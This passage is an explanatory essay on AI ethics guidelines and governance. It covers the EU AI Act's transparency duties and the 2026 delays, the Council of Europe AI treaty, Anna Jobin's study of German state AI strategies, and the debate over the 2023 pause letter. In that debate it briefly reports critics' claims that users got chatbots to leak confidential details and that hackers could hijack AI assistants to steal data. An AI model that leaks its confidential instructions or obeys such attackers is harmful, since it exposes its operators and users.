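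News stories may have influenced students' decisions more than the code did. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company used software to cheat on emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, while students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers to connect their own decisions with such cases. This is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

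### What guidelines might still be good for

Elizabeth Seger defended guidelines in *In defence of principlism in AI ethics and governance* (2022). Seger largely conceded that principles are a poor starting point for deriving detailed rules, but argued that they are valuable mainly for their influence on culture, because they can gradually shape what people who build AI regard as normal and worth worrying about. The ACM experiment doesn't refute this, because a few minutes with a code can't reproduce years of working among people who take it seriously. Such gradual influence is also hard to test, because guidelines will be one of many possible causes if the culture of AI development improves.

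Ienca and Vayena defended the guidelines on more practical grounds. They thought that soft law could influence public decisions and that lawmakers could use the five most common principles to decide where to consider intervening first. They also expected better compliance with laws built on these principles, because companies and governments already accepted them. That seems optimistic, since a firm can easily accept "transparency" in general but fight a particular disclosure rule. Ienca and Vayena insisted, however, that soft law should not replace binding rules and that lawmakers would first have to clear up ambiguities in the principles.

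### Transparency becomes a legal duty

Only 4.5% of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed called for binding rules. The European Union nevertheless adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Article 50 makes part of the most popular principle a legal duty. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the article covers AI systems that interact with people, synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric data. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. They apply whether or not a system counts as high-risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

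Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark its output, in a machine-readable format, as artificially generated or manipulated. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, while older systems had until 2 December 2026, a deadline that has now passed. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that this delay did not apply to the other transparency duties.

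Lawmakers had to choose among the meanings of transparency that the guidelines left open. Article 50 of the EU AI Act mostly requires disclosure that AI is present or that content is artificial. It doesn't require companies to publish source code or explain how a system reached a decision, though some guidelines had demanded these.

The Act's heavier obligations, for high-risk systems, were also due in August 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in late July, and Goodwin reports that it postponed most of these obligations to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, Ropes & Gray gives a date of August 2028. According to the amending regulation, the burden on companies was partly due to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Jobin and colleagues had hoped in 2019 that standards would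 help put principles into practice, but in this case the law was postponed partly because the standards were late.

The same regulation addresses the conflict between fairness and privacy that the guidelines left unresolved. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI, where it is strictly necessary. This makes the balance between fairness and privacy explicit, so people who disagree with it can challenge it.

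Soft law is still in use. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) prepared guidelines on how to follow Article 50. The guidelines would apply only after their formal adoption in all EU languages. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, advises companies to consult them along with a code of practice on AI-generated content. Unlike the 2019 guidelines, these texts explain an existing duty.

The guidelines came before the law, but that doesn't prove that they caused it, still less that the 2019 study did. Transparency was a legal requirement well before the AI Act. Ienca and Vayena pointed out in 2020 that the EU's data protection regulation and the American Fair Credit Reporting Act already required it of institutions that used AI.

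### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe later produced a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it describes as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. Ienca and Vayena had written their report for the Council's AI committee and discussed how principles might become binding international law. The committee therefore had the survey results, but the treaty's drafters may not have relied on them.

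The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Uruguay is the only South American signatory, and no African country has signed. Only the European Union has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* says the treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three member states must still ratify. Ienca's 2019 prediction that a general treaty was unlikely was partly right, because a treaty now exists but most signatories have so far not committed to it by ratifying.

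Disagreement over whom the rules apply to has also carried over into the treaty, which lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's main obligations to them, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025 but has not ratified. Its government, the Federal Council, had announced the plan a month earlier in *AI regulation* (2025), and the Federal Chancellery then expected a bill to be ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. The Federal Office of Communications (2026) now expects the consultation in spring 2027 and says the draft is still being prepared. The bill is to cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

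The Swiss plan also relies on voluntary measures, including industry standards and codes of conduct. The communications office has published a toolkit to help associations and businesses write their own AI guidelines, with ready-made passages at three levels of detail. If many of them use it, Swiss guidelines will show more agreement in a future survey, mostly because they share the same passages rather than because the organizations' views have converged.

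## Jobin's later research and public positions on AI governance

The 2019 survey sorted guidelines by country, and most later researchers also studied national governments and international bodies. After moving to Berlin, Jobin turned to the state level. *AI Federalism* (2021), a working paper Jobin wrote with Güttel, Laura Liebig and Christian Katzenbach, examined what Germany's 16 federal states had published about AI. Liebig was the first author of the final version, published in 2022. The findings belong to all four researchers, and the text doesn't show which ideas were Jobin's.

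### What the German states wanted from AI

The team asked which themes German states raise in their AI policy documents, and how responsibility for AI is and should be divided between the states and the federal government. The states have a lot of power over matters that AI affects, because they run the schools and the police, make media policy, and carry out many federal laws. A reader of the national AI strategy might never learn, for instance, that a state's police force had bought software to predict burglaries.

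Between March and September 2021, the researchers searched the state governments' central websites for the German term for artificial intelligence and its abbreviation, KI. They accepted any policy document that used the term, without defining AI themselves. If a state had several such documents, they kept only those that mentioned AI more than once or had a section on it. The working paper covered 40 documents, three of which the federal government and the states had issued jointly. The final version covered 34, all about the states and published between 2016 and 2021. The team coded them in much the same way as the 2019 guidelines.

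The documents range from full strategies to press releases, and include a study by a research institute in Saxony and a health insurer's proposals for an AI strategy in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia have four documents each, while Saarland hardly deals with AI at all. A press release that doesn't mention privacy is weak evidence that its government didn't care about privacy. With such an uneven sample, the team was probably wise to describe themes mostly through examples, without the kind of table that made the 2019 study easy to cite.

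The states wrote most about research, followed closely by the economy, and wanted to connect the two. North Rhine-Westphalia set up a network to pass knowledge from researchers to medium-sized companies, and Bremen had one mainly for start-ups. Several states tied AI to industries they already had, such as car making in Baden-Württemberg and banking in Hesse. The researchers concluded that all the states approached AI as a means to an economic end.

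The German states also competed with each other. In its 2019 High-Tech Agenda, Bavaria's government called Baden-Württemberg its strongest competitor and pointed out that it planned only 20 new professorships. It added that Schleswig-Holstein was spending just 4.5 million euros, less than 1.5% of Bavaria's investment, implying that Bavaria was investing more than 300 million euros. No other state was this blunt, but Bremen, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein each advertised AI "made in" their own territory, copying a slogan from the national strategy.

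Ethics played a smaller part, and the states took most of it from the national AI strategy and the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Saxony named transparency and non-discrimination as fundamental values, which fall under the two most common principles in the 2019 survey. Much of this agreement probably comes from a shared source, as with guidelines written from the Swiss toolkit.

Several German states consulted their citizens. Hesse planned workshops and hackathons, North Rhine-Westphalia ran an online survey, and Schleswig-Holstein used conferences. The documents generally present knowledge of AI as the main way to get citizens to accept it. Gaining acceptance is a rather limited reason to consult people, since a government that wants it has already decided what the answer should be. In 2019, Jobin and her co-authors considered it an open moral question whether anyone should promote trust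 in AI, and the German documents mostly do not address that question.

The most important finding for governance is that the German states confined themselves to strategy and administration and left the law to the federal government. They could have legislated in some areas, such as education, and American states have passed their own laws on self-driving cars. Some scholars see an advantage in state laws, because a bad rule in one state does less damage than a bad national rule and is easier to reverse. The team warned against simply applying this argument to Germany, where national law generally overrides state law and EU law constrains both.

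However, part of the evidence for the states' reluctance is weak. The researchers read North Rhine-Westphalia's strategy as assigning the legal framework to the federal government, but the sentence they quote describes this only as a task of "the state", which could include North Rhine-Westphalia's own government.

The researchers were surprised that most German states published AI strategies in 2019 or 2020, within about two years of the national one. Earlier work had found that federalism slowed down Germany's online public services because it was hard to settle which level of government was responsible. The researchers suggest that a strategy takes few resources to write and that governments may have wanted one for prestige. Voters may also hold state politicians responsible for federal policy, which gives those politicians a reason to look active, and some states probably hoped for federal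 or European money. These explanations are all plausible, but as in 2019, the researchers couldn't tell which motive mattered most. They also couldn't tell whether any of the policies worked.

HIIG, the Humboldt Institute, published a blog post on the study. The post concludes that research on AI policy may miss an important dimension if it ignores bodies such as federal states, and expresses hope for more studies at every level of government.

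### How AI came to be what it is

In a more theoretical work, *The Becoming of AI*, Jobin and Katzenbach (2023) argue that AI's development depends "just as much" on economic, political and discursive drivers as on improvements in the technology. Discursive drivers are the ways people talk and write about AI. They call AI a key sociotechnical institution, roughly an arrangement of machines, people and expectations that a society comes to organise itself around. They also call its formation contingent, meaning that it could have gone differently.

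The German documents suggest how this might work. A state government declares AI the technology of the future and pays for professorships and research networks. Researchers then have a reason to describe their work as AI, newspapers report an AI boom, and the next government feels it has to keep up, all without anyone needing to settle what AI is.

If Jobin and Katzenbach are right, AI governance starts well before a regulator examines a finished product. Research budgets, public procurement and the definitions that lawmakers choose all influence what gets built and what people regard as normal. When a government publishes an ethics guideline while spending hundreds of millions on being first in AI, the spending is in effect a second policy, and it is likely to matter more than the guideline. On this view, the organisations that wrote guidelines were also helping to establish AI as something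 that needs its own ethics. This explains the 2019 results better than the idea that many organisations independently discovered the same five values.

The weak point is the phrase "just as much". Talk can attract money to a technique, but it can't make the technique work. Governments and journalists were also excited about AI in earlier decades, when the results disappointed them, so excitement alone doesn't explain why the recent wave lasted. A defender could fairly reply that the technical progress itself needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, which somebody had to decide to pay for. This shows that both kinds of cause were necessary, but not that they were equally important, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that.

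Suchman (2023) raises a different worry in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asking how people came to treat AI as a single thing, however much they argue about it, and suggesting that the arguments reinforce the impression. Suchman wasn't replying to Jobin and Katzenbach, but the point applies to anyone who calls AI "an institution". It also applies to the German study, which accepted every document that used the term and so put farming, policing and medicine under one heading, although the systems involved may have little in common. That was a sensible way to study how governments use the label, but researchers can learn much less from it about the technology.

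Offert and Dhaliwal (2024), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, criticise the wider field's methods. They think scholars read too much into single examples, rely on theories made for earlier kinds of computing, and focus too much on a simple cause-and-effect model of harm. The second complaint is the most relevant, because Jobin and Katzenbach build on critical studies of algorithms, and Jobin's own early research was about search advertising. Ideas that explain how advertisers deal with Google may or may not explain how a large language model comes about. The third complaint hardly applies to their chapter, which is about how AI is formed, not about tracing particular harms to particular systems.

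Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen and Lorimer treat AI as a political concept and analyse what influential technology commentators say about it in public. They find that these commentators ascribe agency to AI while obscuring the people who develop it, and that their assumptions about time leave less room for democratic intervention. People who believe that a technology will arrive on a certain date whatever they do will see little to decide by voting.

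In 2025, Jobin co-edited an issue of the journal *Big Data & Society* on how AI becomes controversial, according to the Human-IST Institute, her department at Fribourg. University researchers in Fribourg are also leading a project with Swiss and Japanese partners that studies AI as a cultural phenomenon.

### The 2023 call for a pause

A major controversy about AI began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which had earlier issued the Asilomar principles, published an open letter. The signatories called for an immediate six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model.

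IR Impact's *Is Elon Musk's call for a pause on AI the right move?* (2023) reports that they called for the pause because they thought AI systems able to compete with humans could pose profound risks to society and humanity. They held that developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This confidence should be well justified, and greater for systems with larger potential effects. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if that couldn't happen quickly.

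This demand was much more definite than most of those in the 2019 guidelines. An outsider could in principle check whether a company is training a larger model, but can't easily check whether it is "responsible". The signatories also asked for hard law if voluntary action failed. Their condition about confidence was vaguer because they didn't say who would judge it. Six months is also a short time to justify confidence about something nobody has built yet.

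The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the letter and defended it on his website in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He denied that it was alarmist, saying that nobody, including the people who had built the largest models, could be certain that such tools would never be used in catastrophic ways. He said the signatories did not claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, a claim he considered technically wrong. He was more worried about what people with bad intentions, or people unaware of the consequences, might do with these systems. He also thought that concentrating so much power in a few individuals, companies or countries would endanger democracy, global security and the working of markets.

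Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed the letter in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They pointed to security problems in existing models. Users had got nearly every released chatbot to leak confidential details about itself, and even without more capable models, attackers might hack AI-based personal assistants to steal data, shut down systems or spread worms across the internet. They also feared that exaggerated claims would lead companies to lock their models down further, making it harder for academics to help fix the problems.

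The two sides were closer on misuse than the title of the critics' article suggests, since Bengio also put human misuse first. They differed more on whether halting the next model would help. Narayanan and Kapoor had the better argument on existing harms, because a pause in training does not fix a chatbot that leaks data and is already on sale. But they couldn't rule out new dangers from later models, which the pause was meant to address. Developers did not pause, so the effect of a six-month pause is unknown.

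Ienca, Jobin's co-author on the 2019 survey, also responded to the letter in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* comment, *Don’t pause giant AI for the wrong reasons* (Ienca, 2023). He was its sole author, so it can't be taken to represent Jobin's or Vayena's views. The title leaves open the possibility of a pause for better reasons. He cites the 2019 survey, the letter, a response to the letter by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, and a report on governing DNA synthesis and synthetic biology. These references connect his comment to the debate over which risks should come first, but they don't show which reasons he considered wrong, since scholars also cite work they reject.

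Jobin's own position on the letter and the proposed pause is not established. HIIG lists three press appearances by Jobin on 31 March 2023, in the newspaper *taz*, on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org and in the policy briefing *Tagesspiegel Background*. All three headlines are sceptical of the letter or of a moratorium, but editors usually write headlines and a news article may quote several people who disagree, so the headlines may not reflect Jobin's views. HIIG also lists appearances on the broadcaster ZDF on 2 June and in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 10 June, under headlines about the risks of AI and about AI getting out of control. These came more than two months after the letter and may not have been about it.

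### The media commission

Jobin's main public office is in media policy. On 11 June 2021 the Federal Council appointed Jobin to chair the Federal Media Commission, according to the Federal Office of Communications' *New Chair appointed to Federal Media Commission* (2021). The previous chair, Otfried Jarren, was to step down at the end of September. Ten days before the appointment, according to HIIG, Jobin spoke about AI technology, hype and ethics at a dinner for members of the Swiss parliament. Jobin's CV lists no party affiliation.

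According to the CV, the Commission's subjects are digital media trends, support for the media and public service. As an advisory body, it can recommend that the government subsidise newspapers or regulate online platforms, but can't do either itself. Its influence depends on whether ministers and members of parliament take its advice. In this respect it resembles the expert committees that wrote many of the 2019 guidelines.

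In August 2024 the media group Tamedia announced that it would cut almost 300 jobs at its newsrooms and printing plants. At Swiss Radio Day in Zurich that week, Jobin said that the country had to react and should continue to discuss direct funding of the media, according to The Swiss Times' *President of the Media Commission calls for a response to the industry* (2024). "We don't want media deserts," she said. She considered private media indispensable for diversity and called journalism's role in democracy "existential". In her view, the media need money to produce good journalism, experiment and go where the audience is. Her remarks as chair are not automatically the Commission's position.

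Direct funding might make journalists hesitate to criticise the government that pays them. A fixed formula that gives officials no say over individual newsrooms' funding would reduce this risk, though lawmakers could still threaten to cut the total. Jobin called for the discussion to continue but did not endorse a particular scheme. The reported remarks were about money and jobs, and did not mention AI.

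### Interviews on art and hallucinations

Jobin has spoken about AI more directly in interviews with the Swiss press. In May 2024 she explained to the newspaper *La Liberté* how AI works and why people should not compare its output to human artistic creation, according to the Human-IST Institute.

In June 2026 the online publication *Watson* interviewed Jobin about AI hallucinations, which are answers that sound plausible but are wrong or inconsistent. The Human-IST Institute's *Anna Jobin explains AI hallucinations in an interview with Watson* (2026) summarises the conversation. Jobin urged people to stay vigilant and check answers against other sources, and discussed the responsibility of the companies behind the models to make them safer.

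Both are reasonable, but it matters how the work is divided. Checking an answer takes time, and someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness may not know which other source to trust. A provider that reduces the error rate does so for all its users at once. But as long as some errors remain, users will have to check anything important. The 2019 guidelines left open who is responsible for AI, a question that has practical consequences here. The transparency duties that took effect in the EU in August 2026 help only a little, because knowing that a machine wrote an answer doesn't tell the reader whether it is true.
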